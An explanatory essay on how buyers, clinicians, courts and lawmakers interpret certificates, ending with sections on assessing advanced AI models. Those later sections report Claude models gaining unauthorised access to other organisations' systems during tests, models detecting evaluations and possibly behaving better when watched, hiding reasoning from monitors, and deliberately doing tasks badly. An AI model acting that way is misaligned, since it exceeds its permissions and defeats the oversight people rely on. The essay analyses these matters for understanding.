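Even an interested reader could struggle to find out what a certification covers. TRUSTe (2006) defended its programme in a blog post, and a commenter there listed complaints that the company had turned away because they concerned software rather than websites. The commenter couldn't find this limit on TRUSTe's site and asked where to read about it. This is one critic's account, but Edelman's comparison of the rules also shows that TRUSTe didn't restrict the software a certified site offered for download. A site could therefore keep its privacy seal while giving visitors a program that tracked them.

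Sellers may omit the scope without meaning to deceive anyone. A logo has little room for text, and the person who designs the website may never have seen the certificate. The earlier finding about longer audit reports also suggests that printing more detail might not stop people from misreading the certification.

### When the worse products get certified

A reader could understand exactly what a certifier tests and still trust a certificate too much, because its value also depends on who applies. Economists call it adverse selection when the people or products that come forward are worse than average in a way others can't see. Just as bad drivers may buy the most insurance, makers of bad products may be keener than others to get a certificate.

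Suppose 70% of the hiring tools on the market are good. A certifier passes 95% of the good ones it examines and 30% of the bad ones. If every maker applies, the probability that a certified tool is good is

(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) ≈ 0.88

Now suppose that well-known makers of good tools don't bother to apply, while makers of bad tools need something to reassure their customers. If only 40% of the applicants are good, the probability becomes

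(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.68

The certifier is just as accurate as before, but an employer who pays extra for a certified tool is now slightly less likely to get a good one than an employer who picks at random from the market, where 70% of tools are good. With these pass rates, this happens whenever fewer than about 42% of the tools submitted for certification are good.

Edelman shows that, in general, a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products are more likely than bad ones to hold it. That likelihood depends on both the chance of applying and the chance of passing. Suppose a market has 700 good tools and 300 bad ones, and 40 of the good and 60 of the bad apply. If the certifier passes 38 of the good applicants and 18 of the bad, then 5.4% of all the good tools and 6% of all the bad ones are certified, so the certificate should not raise a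 buyer's confidence.

To see whether this happens in practice, Edelman compared about half a million popular websites with and without seals. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to each website with a different email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman treated sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy.

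| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. BBBOnLine required more of applicants, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Edelman credits the stricter checks for BBBOnLine's better result, but the difference between its sites and uncertified ones wasn't statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was that BBBOnLine's were more likely to be untrustworthy.

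In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified. According to TRUSTe, one of the four certified sites that Edelman had singled out was on the member list only because of a database error. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

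TRUSTe's standard didn't prohibit sending large numbers of emails, so the objection about what SiteAdvisor measures is a fair defence of the standard. It is a weaker answer to the claim of adverse selection, because a test that ignores email volume should pass heavy and light senders at about the same rate. A surplus of heavy senders among certified sites therefore probably comes from who applied. Learning that the standard didn't cover email volume would hardly have reassured visitors. Edelman argues that users who don't know a seal's rules treat it as a general sign of good conduct. Houston and Taylor observed the same inference from one property to another.

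If a seal is uninformative, people should eventually stop trusting it and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests it can survive because some users learn slowly. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and their reputation may have helped the less careful sites that joined later. By his measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

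The same could happen with new AI certificates. Careful companies may be the first to apply, and buyers who come to trust the certificate because of them may keep trusting it after less careful companies join. Certifiers would have little immediate reason to prevent this because, as Edelman notes of web seals, they earn a fee only when they certify a site.

### People who doubt seals

Some people are suspicious of seals. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) showed 757 US participants the website of an invented cloud storage service with an invented seal, "Trusted Cloud". Four of the five groups then read a magazine article that presented the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not, while the fifth group read no article.

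Participants believed the seal and trusted its issuer most when the article was positive about both. When the article cast doubt on the issuer's credibility, praise for the seal did not make participants rate it as more reliable. So people use information about an issuer when they are given it. Those who mistrusted the issuer also tended to mistrust the storage service, and those who disbelieved the seal felt less protected. Lins and colleagues call this a "boomerang effect" because a service that displays the seal to win trust may lose trust instead.

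The experiment only shows how people respond after reading bad news about a seal, which most shoppers never do. It also can't show that a doubtful seal is worse than no seal, because all five groups saw the seal.

Other research has found that people react little to seals. In *Third Party Assurances*, Kimery and McCord (2002) tested five versions of an imitation shopping site and found that seals in general didn't increase trust in the retailer, although a privacy seal had a small positive effect. An experiment with 240 people by Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) supports the idea of a "trust tipping point", above which seals have no significant effect. Reading a seal as a guarantee is therefore common, but so are doubting it and ignoring it.

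Relying on a certifier without knowing the details can also be reasonable. In the example where every maker applies, an employer who picks any certified tool reduces her risk of getting a bad one from 30% to 12% without having to understand the test. She only has to be right that the certifier is competent, that it tests for what she cares about, and that good makers apply as readily as bad ones. An employer who ignores all certificates because some are worthless would still face the 30% risk.

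## How do business buyers, clinicians, courts and lawmakers read certificates?

People who use certificates at work have a better chance than shoppers of finding out what one covers, and more reason to try. A company buying hiring software can ask the seller for the certificate and the test report behind the logo, a doctor can look up what a regulator required of a diagnostic tool, and a judge can hear expert witnesses. There is little direct evidence on whether they find out what a certificate covers. Researchers have surveyed business leaders about their attitudes and vocabulary, but the evidence on courts and lawmakers consists mostly of judgments, statutes and speeches, which don't measure how well anyone understands certificates.

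### Buyers, investors and insurers

Business buyers often make certification a condition of purchase. An employer buying hiring software, for example, might accept bids only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how a company manages its AI work. This condition can exclude the most accurate tool. If one supplier's tool rejects 0.1% of qualified applicants and another's rejects 3%, but only the second supplier is certified, the employer can consider only the less accurate tool.

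The employer may have read the certificate correctly. She may want a supplier that keeps records and corrects its mistakes, and the certificate is reasonable evidence of that. But she would be wrong to skip the accuracy test because both remaining suppliers had "passed". The condition also burdens small suppliers. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favoured voluntary certification as a help to buyers but reported concerns that a mandatory scheme would give established companies an advantage. A voluntary scheme could have a similar effect if enough large buyers demand the same certificate.

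BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), which drew on a FocalData poll of more than 850 business leaders, reports that 54% would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. Biometric Update gives the figure as 67%, attributing it to FocalData research cited by BSI, but this is probably wrong. In the 2025 poll, 67% is the share who would trust AI tools more if there were more transparency about the data the tools use, so somebody may have confused the two numbers. Biometric Update could be describing a newer poll, but the other survey figures in its article match the 2025 results.

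BSI sells validation, so it benefits from either figure. The question asked only whether validation would increase trust, so a leader who would insist on seeing error rates and one who would be satisfied with a logo could both say yes.

Other answers in the poll suggest that many companies would struggle to check an AI tool themselves. Only 35% of the leaders said their organisation had a standardised way to assess whether a tool was acting as intended, and 30% said it had a process for assessing the risks from AI tools. Companies without such a process have the most to gain from an outside check but are unlikely to notice what it left out.

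Business leaders know more of the vocabulary than the public. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study for the UK government, surveyed 1,347 leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 people whose businesses develop or use AI. Almost all the survey respondents were familiar with risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessment (61%), and only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Members of the public in the UK focus groups dismissed "conformity assessment" as jargon.

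Familiarity is a weak measure of understanding, since about one in six people in Amtivo's survey claimed to know what an invented trust mark meant. When Houghton and King asked whether "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings, only half the respondents said they did. Some explained the difference well, describing an audit as a formal check by an outsider and testing as something a company can do itself. They also thought an audit checks compliance with principles more than how well a system performs, which is roughly right for an audit of a management system. One developer of self-driving vehicles said the real question was "what are you assuring?"

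Sellers can influence what an evaluation covers. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, which promotes accountants as evaluators of AI, describes a step that Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls "scope negotiation". Before the examination, the vendor works out which AI risks it is trying to control, and this later helps determine the criteria. Some tailoring makes sense, because software that books holidays can tolerate more errors than software for heart surgery. But a hiring tool's maker might worry most about leaks of applicants' data, and could then show buyers a report that finds no security problems but doesn't cover wrongful rejections.

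An employer that asks for the report may not learn what the evaluation left out. Supkis Cheek says most companies give customers the results in something like a SOC 3 report, a summary that accountants write for general readers. The employer would also need the criteria and the evaluator's list of exclusions.

Biometric Update reports that investors and insurers also increasingly want third-party evidence, but gives no figures. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a piece of legal advice, has the most detailed account of how investors could use this evidence. The lawyers suggest finding out whether a company has commissioned an audit, which framework the auditor used, what problems it found and how the company fixed them. They treat a missing audit as a reason to ask more questions. This is a careful way to read a certificate,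 but investors may not follow the advice.

Insurers are better placed than most buyers to learn what a certificate is worth, because they see the claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use certified tools and 1,000 that use uncertified ones, and in a year receives 20 claims from the first group and 30 from the second. That gap could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.15). If the same rates continued for three years, chance would be a poor explanation (*p* ≈ 0.01).

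The insurer still wouldn't know whether certified tools are safer or whether careful companies tend to buy them. It can set premiums without knowing, since the certificate predicts claims either way, but the answer matters a great deal to a careless employer who hopes buying a certified tool will prevent mistakes.

### Doctors and patients

A doctor must decide whether to use an AI tool and how much weight to give its results. In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through FDA clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is equivalent to an existing one. The riskiest devices instead need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. People often call both cleared and approved devices "FDA-approved".

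FDA clearance often doesn't require a new clinical trial. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). A doctor who wanted to read the evidence for an authorised device would therefore often find none. Some of the 226 may still have been tested on patients, because makers may have given the agency data that they never published.

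Clinicians need to interpret even good evidence in light of how common a disease is among their own patients. Suppose a cleared tool detects 90% of patients who have an eye disease and gives 90% of patients without it a negative result. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of the tool's positive results are right. In a general practice where 2% have it, only 16% are right, so a doctor there should expect most positive results to be false alarms, even though the tool and its clearance are the same.

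Nobody seems to have measured how well doctors understand the clearance of AI devices. Pharmacists overestimated what drug approval implies, which suggests that medical training doesn't prevent such mistakes, but drugs go through a different procedure. As for patients, the survey by Carmona Clavijo and colleagues didn't test whether FDA approval changes how much people trust a diagnostic AI tool. An experiment could test this by describing the same tool to three groups, as FDA-approved, as FDA-cleared, or with no mention of the FDA. If people trusted the "approved" and "cleared" tools equally, they would probably be missing the difference between the two procedures.

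Official permission can also come with conditions that are hard to fit into a headline. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review ran the headline *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

Every patient in the pilot uses a state-approved service, but physician oversight loosens as the pilot grows. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before they get any medicine. The 300th patient gets the prescription first, and a physician reviews it afterwards. After the 500th patient, physicians check only a weekly sample, so they may never see a later patient's prescription.

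The gradual approach is sensible because each stage produces evidence for the next. But the evidence will be limited when the reviews become rarer. If physicians found no serious errors in 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the 3/*n* rule. A clean record with acne creams would also be weak evidence of how the AI would handle riskier drugs.

### Courts

When a product hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether its maker took reasonable care or whether the product was defective. A certificate can help the maker, but it rarely settles the case. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of US law. Under its 1998 restatement of product liability law, compliance with a safety regulation is likewise evidence about the risks the regulation is meant to reduce, but a court can still find the product defective.

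The scope of a rule therefore also matters in court. If a warehouse robot meets a rule about collisions and its battery then burns a worker, the maker's compliance with that rule is weak evidence that the battery was safe. The injured worker's lawyers have good reason to point this out, but nobody is responsible for telling a shopper what a certification logo doesn't cover.

Two US Supreme Court cases about heart devices made by Medtronic show how much the type of approval can matter. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued after part of her FDA-cleared pacemaker failed. The Court let her claims proceed, partly because the clearance process focused on equivalence rather than safety.

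In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with FDA premarket approval burst while a doctor was using it to widen a patient's artery. The Court ruled that federal law barred the patient's claims about the catheter's design and labelling, because a jury could otherwise impose different requirements from those the agency had approved. Makers can still face claims that they broke the FDA's own requirements. The Court had noted in *Lohr* that premarket review took the agency an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for clearance.

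The justices looked at what the agency had examined and gave much more legal weight to the more thorough procedure. Patients may be surprised that if they choose a device with premarket approval, which the FDA has examined more closely, they may have less chance of compensation if its approved design causes harm. Most medical AI is cleared rather than approved, so its makers usually have less protection from such claims.

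These cases show how judges apply a particular law, but not how jurors think. Jurors are members of the public and may read "certified" as broadly as anyone else. A judge can tell them that a certificate is only one piece of evidence, but we can't tell from legal doctrine how much weight they then give it. The protection in *Riegel* also depends on a federal statute about medical devices. A private AI certificate would need its own law to have a similar effect, and several US states have considered passing one.

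### Lawmakers and California's SB 813

California came closest to turning a certificate into a legal shield. State senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies, designated by the state's attorney general, to certify AI. Its sponsor was Fathom, the advocacy group behind the US survey on who should govern AI. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers. Legislators changed both the check and its legal effect several times:

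| Version | What outside bodies would do | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certify developers or their products | A defence against all claims except intentional misconduct |
| After an April 2025 hearing | Certify particular models and applications | The court presumes that the developer took care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| June 2026 | Check systems against state minimum or advanced standards | No special effect |
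| Signed September 2026 | Audit internal controls, processes or systems | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The committee's staff illustrated the first version with the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but uses the vehicles anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the pedestrian's family could have recovered damages from the company or the developer only by proving intentional misconduct. The second version protected only developers, and the family could have challenged the presumption with evidence of carelessness. Under the law as passed, a court can consider an audit along with the other evidence.

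Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate well. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that independent specialists could set strong standards and keep them up to date, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt the technology. Legal protection would also have given developers a reason to volunteer for checks that cost money and might expose faults.

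The committee's staff replied that near-total immunity would weaken the incentive to keep looking for problems after certification. A company using a certified product might even avoid investigating the product's dangers so that nobody could accuse it of causing harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers could lower their standards. Business groups also opposed the bill for other reasons, including its vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

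The critics had the better argument about immunity, which would have treated a certificate as proof that a product was safe enough, whatever later evidence showed. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US digital rights group CDT, points out that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Immunity based on such tests would leave injured people to bear the losses when the tests were wrong. The case against a presumption is weaker, because the injured person could still present evidence.

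The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such cases, argued that courts didn't need a new rule because a company could already tell a court that it had followed a good standard, and the court could decide how much that mattered. The final law is close to this position. The bill had stalled in 2025, when Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned a new version with a different form of legal protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the much weaker version on 9 September 2026.

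The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require anyone to commission an audit in order to develop or use AI in California. If someone sues over harm, the fact that an auditor has "performed" an audit under an identified standard is relevant to the case, but the clause doesn't mention the audit's result. A developer could cite an audit as a sign of care, and an injured person could cite the same audit to show that the developer knew about a fault and ignored it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say the clause's exact meaning is unclear but think courts may count an audit in a developer's favour.

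Late changes to the bill also affected what a buyer can learn from an audit. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted definition instead covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of a hiring tool could therefore focus on how the maker supervises its work without covering how often the tool rejects qualified people.

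The June version of California's SB 813 would have required a state commission to label each standard "minimum" or "advanced" and state which uses of AI it covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators dropped the commission and its standards in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change and argued that companies' own impact assessments and risk programmes can support responsible AI without the problems that outside audits create. Buyers will now have to find out for themselves which standard an auditor used and how demanding it was.

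Public statements about the law have been broader than its text. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the companion law that creates a register of auditors, said that outside auditors are "essential to ensuring AI is safe". The CBS News article that quotes her is headlined *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but the laws don't require developers to get an audit. A reader who saw only the headline could conclude that any AI product on sale in California must have passed one. Politicians simplify to persuade, so Bauer-Kahan's remark doesn't show that she misunderstands her own law, but voters are more likely to hear the remark than to read the statute.

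Legislators anticipated that people might read the state's criteria for auditors as an endorsement of AI systems, so the state must publish a prominent statement that the criteria don't endorse any system. The statement will appear on a government website, where few buyers are likely to look. According to Mondaq, the companion law requires auditors to show their state registration number in advertisements for their audits. The number helps careful buyers look up an auditor, but others may take it as a sign that the state endorses the auditor's conclusions. The same law also requires audit reports to describe the audit's scope and limitations, which is more useful to people who get hold of a report.

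Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in May 2026 to test a similar idea. Fathom (2026) says the bill offers companies a "trusted seal of approval" and supporting evidence if someone sues, and that the state will set the safety standards. But private verifiers have a larger role according to the official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Up to five verifiers can take part in a pilot that ends in March 2031. Each must propose its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and targets it will use, and a state commissioner decides which verifiers to admit. Unless the commissioner requires common limits, two products could earn seals in the same programme by meeting different limits.

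## What can a certificate say about an advanced general-purpose model?

The uses of a general-purpose model aren't fixed in advance, so one person may use it to draft a contract while another asks it whether a child's fever needs a doctor. Companies also turn these models into agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or internal files. An accurate certificate for a general-purpose model can therefore cover only a small part of what people do with it. Someone who reads that certificate as "safe" overestimates what it covers by more than someone who makes the same mistake with a certificate for a hiring tool.

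The closest things to certificates for the most advanced models are the developers' own risk reports, outside reviews of those reports, and tests by government institutes.

### Tools and permissions

Suppose the employer replaces her hiring tool with an agent built on a general-purpose model. An assessor tested the model on reading and summarising applications, but the employer then also lets the agent send emails and change the interview calendar. In the test, a recruiter could correct a mistaken summary. Now the agent can act on the same mistake and send 300 rejection letters overnight, so its errors do more harm even though it makes no more of them than before.

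According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the same is true of agents in general. The more access an agent has and the higher the stakes of its task, the more harm it can do by acting wrongly or going beyond its instructions.

No assessor can test every version of such an agent. If customers can switch each of ten tools on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 set-ups, and testing each one 1,000 times would take over a million trials. With twenty tools, there are more than a million set-ups. An assessor has to pick a few, and readers need to know which ones. A certificate could also set a condition, such as requiring a person to approve every message the agent sends. The employer would then have to keep to it, and it may be that nobody checks whether she does.

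Results also depend on the test's design. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the journalist Caroline Ryan reports advice on safety scores from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Scores can change with the order of the answer options. A test that asks one question at a time can miss a model that responds well to the first message and badly to the fifth. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would not help a person in crisis.

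### Changes after the test

Developers can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, and can change the model's instructions, filters and tools at any time. The models are also improving faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* covers an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, which found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmark tests in the past year as in the two years before. By that measure, an assessment of Anthropic's best model now goes out of date about twice as fast.

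Some safety tests use a version of a model that was never sold. AISI's researchers deliberately remove many of the restrictions found in public versions before testing, to learn what the model could do if someone misused it, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*. A bad result may therefore overstate the danger of the public version. But the public version could also be more dangerous than a good result suggests, if customers later connect it to tools that the testers left out.

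### Hazards nobody has listed

In ISO and IEC's technical sense, a "safe" product protects people from recognised hazards, but experts on advanced AI disagree about which hazards to recognise. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that there was "no complete consensus" even among researchers about what the risks are and how big they are (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). A committee writing a minimum standard for these models would still have to choose which hazards it covers.

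Past failures can also be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The fourth was in a set of relevant transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked.

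Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further incidents of similar severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search, but it doesn't give a failure rate. About 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little opportunity to do the same thing. The search also relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise bad behaviour by the others.

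### When a model suspects a test

A restaurant may clean its kitchen because it knows an inspector is coming. An advanced model can also detect signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of cases in one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

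The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or how often the model would suspect a test in ordinary use. If it suspected one just as often in ordinary use, its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide. Test results are misleading when a model suspects tests more often in the laboratory than in ordinary use and behaves better when it suspects one.

In a hypothetical example, an assessor runs 1,000 cases, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. It misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and then in 5% of cases. The assessor should therefore expect only two failures, both from the other 40 cases, and has about a 13% chance of seeing none. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of cases in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 4.5% of them.

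Completing 1,000 independent trials without a failure would normally support an upper limit of about 0.3% on a model's failure rate. The certificate would be accurate in reporting 1,000 trials, but only 40 of them show how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Forty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may take actions it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet.

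Assessors can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less dependable. AISI reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The model may therefore have suspected a test in some of the 4% of cases where it didn't mention the possibility. In March, METR (2026) had similarly warned, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests.

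One response is to rely less on tests before release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A certificate issued at release can draw only on the audits. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

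### What Anthropic meant by "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a document of nearly 200 pages, rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deliberately doing a task badly and hiding it. Anyone who sees only the word "low" could easily take it to mean more than it does.

| | What the rating covers | What a lay reader may add |
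|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models | Wrong medical advice, leaked data, lost jobs |
| Models | Those Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including one it used only internally | Whichever Claude model is on sale today |
| Use | Largely Anthropic's own use of its models | The reader's use |
| Source of the rating | Anthropic | An independent tester |
| Meaning of "low" | A judgement with stated limitations | Practically zero |

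The row on use may be the most surprising. Anthropic's staff use its models in their own work, so a misaligned model could do damage inside the company. Two of the claims behind the rating are about catastrophic harm starting from internal use, and another is that outside use is comparatively unlikely to cause such harm. This is a sensible priority for the company, but much of the argument therefore has little to do with a customer asking Claude about a tenancy agreement.

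The rating also doesn't mean that the models are fully aligned. Anthropic accepts that there is some known misalignment, but argues that the expected harm from it is low. It considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", but if there were any, catastrophic harm from it would be only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, in Anthropic's view.

Verbal ratings like these can obscure how large a risk is. If "very unlikely" meant a 3% chance of severe misalignment, and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance of mitigating the catastrophic harm from it, the chance of unmitigated catastrophic harm would be 3% × 40% = 1.2%, or about one in 80. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may have much smaller ones in mind. But most people would not call a one in 80 chance of catastrophe low, even though both phrases sound fairly reassuring.

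Anthropic also lists ways its assessment could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, they might recognize more often that they are being tested, and some forms of misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find than it expects.

The rating had also risen. Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Someone who sees only the 2026 rating of "low" could take it as good news.

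### What the outside reviewers agreed with

METR reviewed the rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

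A car with unreliable brakes isn't very dangerous if it can't go faster than walking pace. An inspector could truthfully call the risk low, but the owner would need to know why before fitting a bigger engine. The reason for a low-risk rating matters for AI models too, because they keep gaining capabilities. When METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, it also relied partly on that model's limited capabilities. An assessment justified this way can become outdated even if the model develops no new fault.

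Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much anyone can learn from the rating. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would lead to a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also lead to a "low" rating 60% of the time when the risk is high, the rating should reduce her estimate only to 14%. If they would do so just 5% of the time, the same rating should reduce her estimate to about 1%.

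METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even someone who read the whole public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Even the review was limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Scripps News reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In conformity assessment terms, the result was a company's statement about itself with independent commentary, which is more than a self-declaration but less than a certificate.

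In a headline about this review, a journalist could accurately report either that independent experts agree the risk is low or that they found the company's safety case far from adequate. People who saw only the first headline would probably think the experts had checked the model and found it well behaved.

There seem to be no studies of how lay people interpret such ratings of general-purpose models. The experiments on certificates used simpler systems, such as MyJob, FinBot and imaginary smart fridges, so the right-hand column of the table is a prediction from that work. The prediction could be wrong in either direction, because frequent news about AI incidents might make people doubt any reassuring rating, while familiarity with a chatbot they use every day might make them accept one too easily.

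### Close to a threshold

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

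Reporting only that a result is below a threshold can hide how close it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

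The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to the threshold.

The public can't examine most of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But the public has to take those conclusions largely on trust, whereas an employer can ask a hiring tool's maker for the full test report.

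### Tests by government institutes

AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye explains. It shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. AISI's own reports also say that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended, which a certifier would be unlikely to say about products it had certified. Yet if a developer announced that AISI had tested its model before release, many people would probably take this as approval, as they do with medicines.

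The tests differ between countries as well. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that regulators and institutes use different methods, so some people argue that the results can't justify declaring a model safe or unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic, which submitted models, also objected to the lack of common standards.

Raconteur's figures from earlier AISI tests show why a simple pass would be hard to define. Across 22 models, about 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of around 3%. Every model had at least one successful attack against it, so a standard that allowed none would have failed all 22. Anyone setting a pass mark would have to decide how many successful attacks, and of what kind, to tolerate.

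An institute may also work with a company without testing every model it makes. AISI's access to models before release depends on voluntary agreements. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A UK minister later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models but didn't name all of them. A customer who hears that "the government tests Anthropic's models" could therefore be using one it hasn't tested.

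### The 2026 argument over certification

Hassabis wants stronger checks than this. In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his proposal for a US body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. Under the plan described in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, developers would share new models with the body 30 days before release. At first, the law would not require models to pass its assessment, but once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests regularly.

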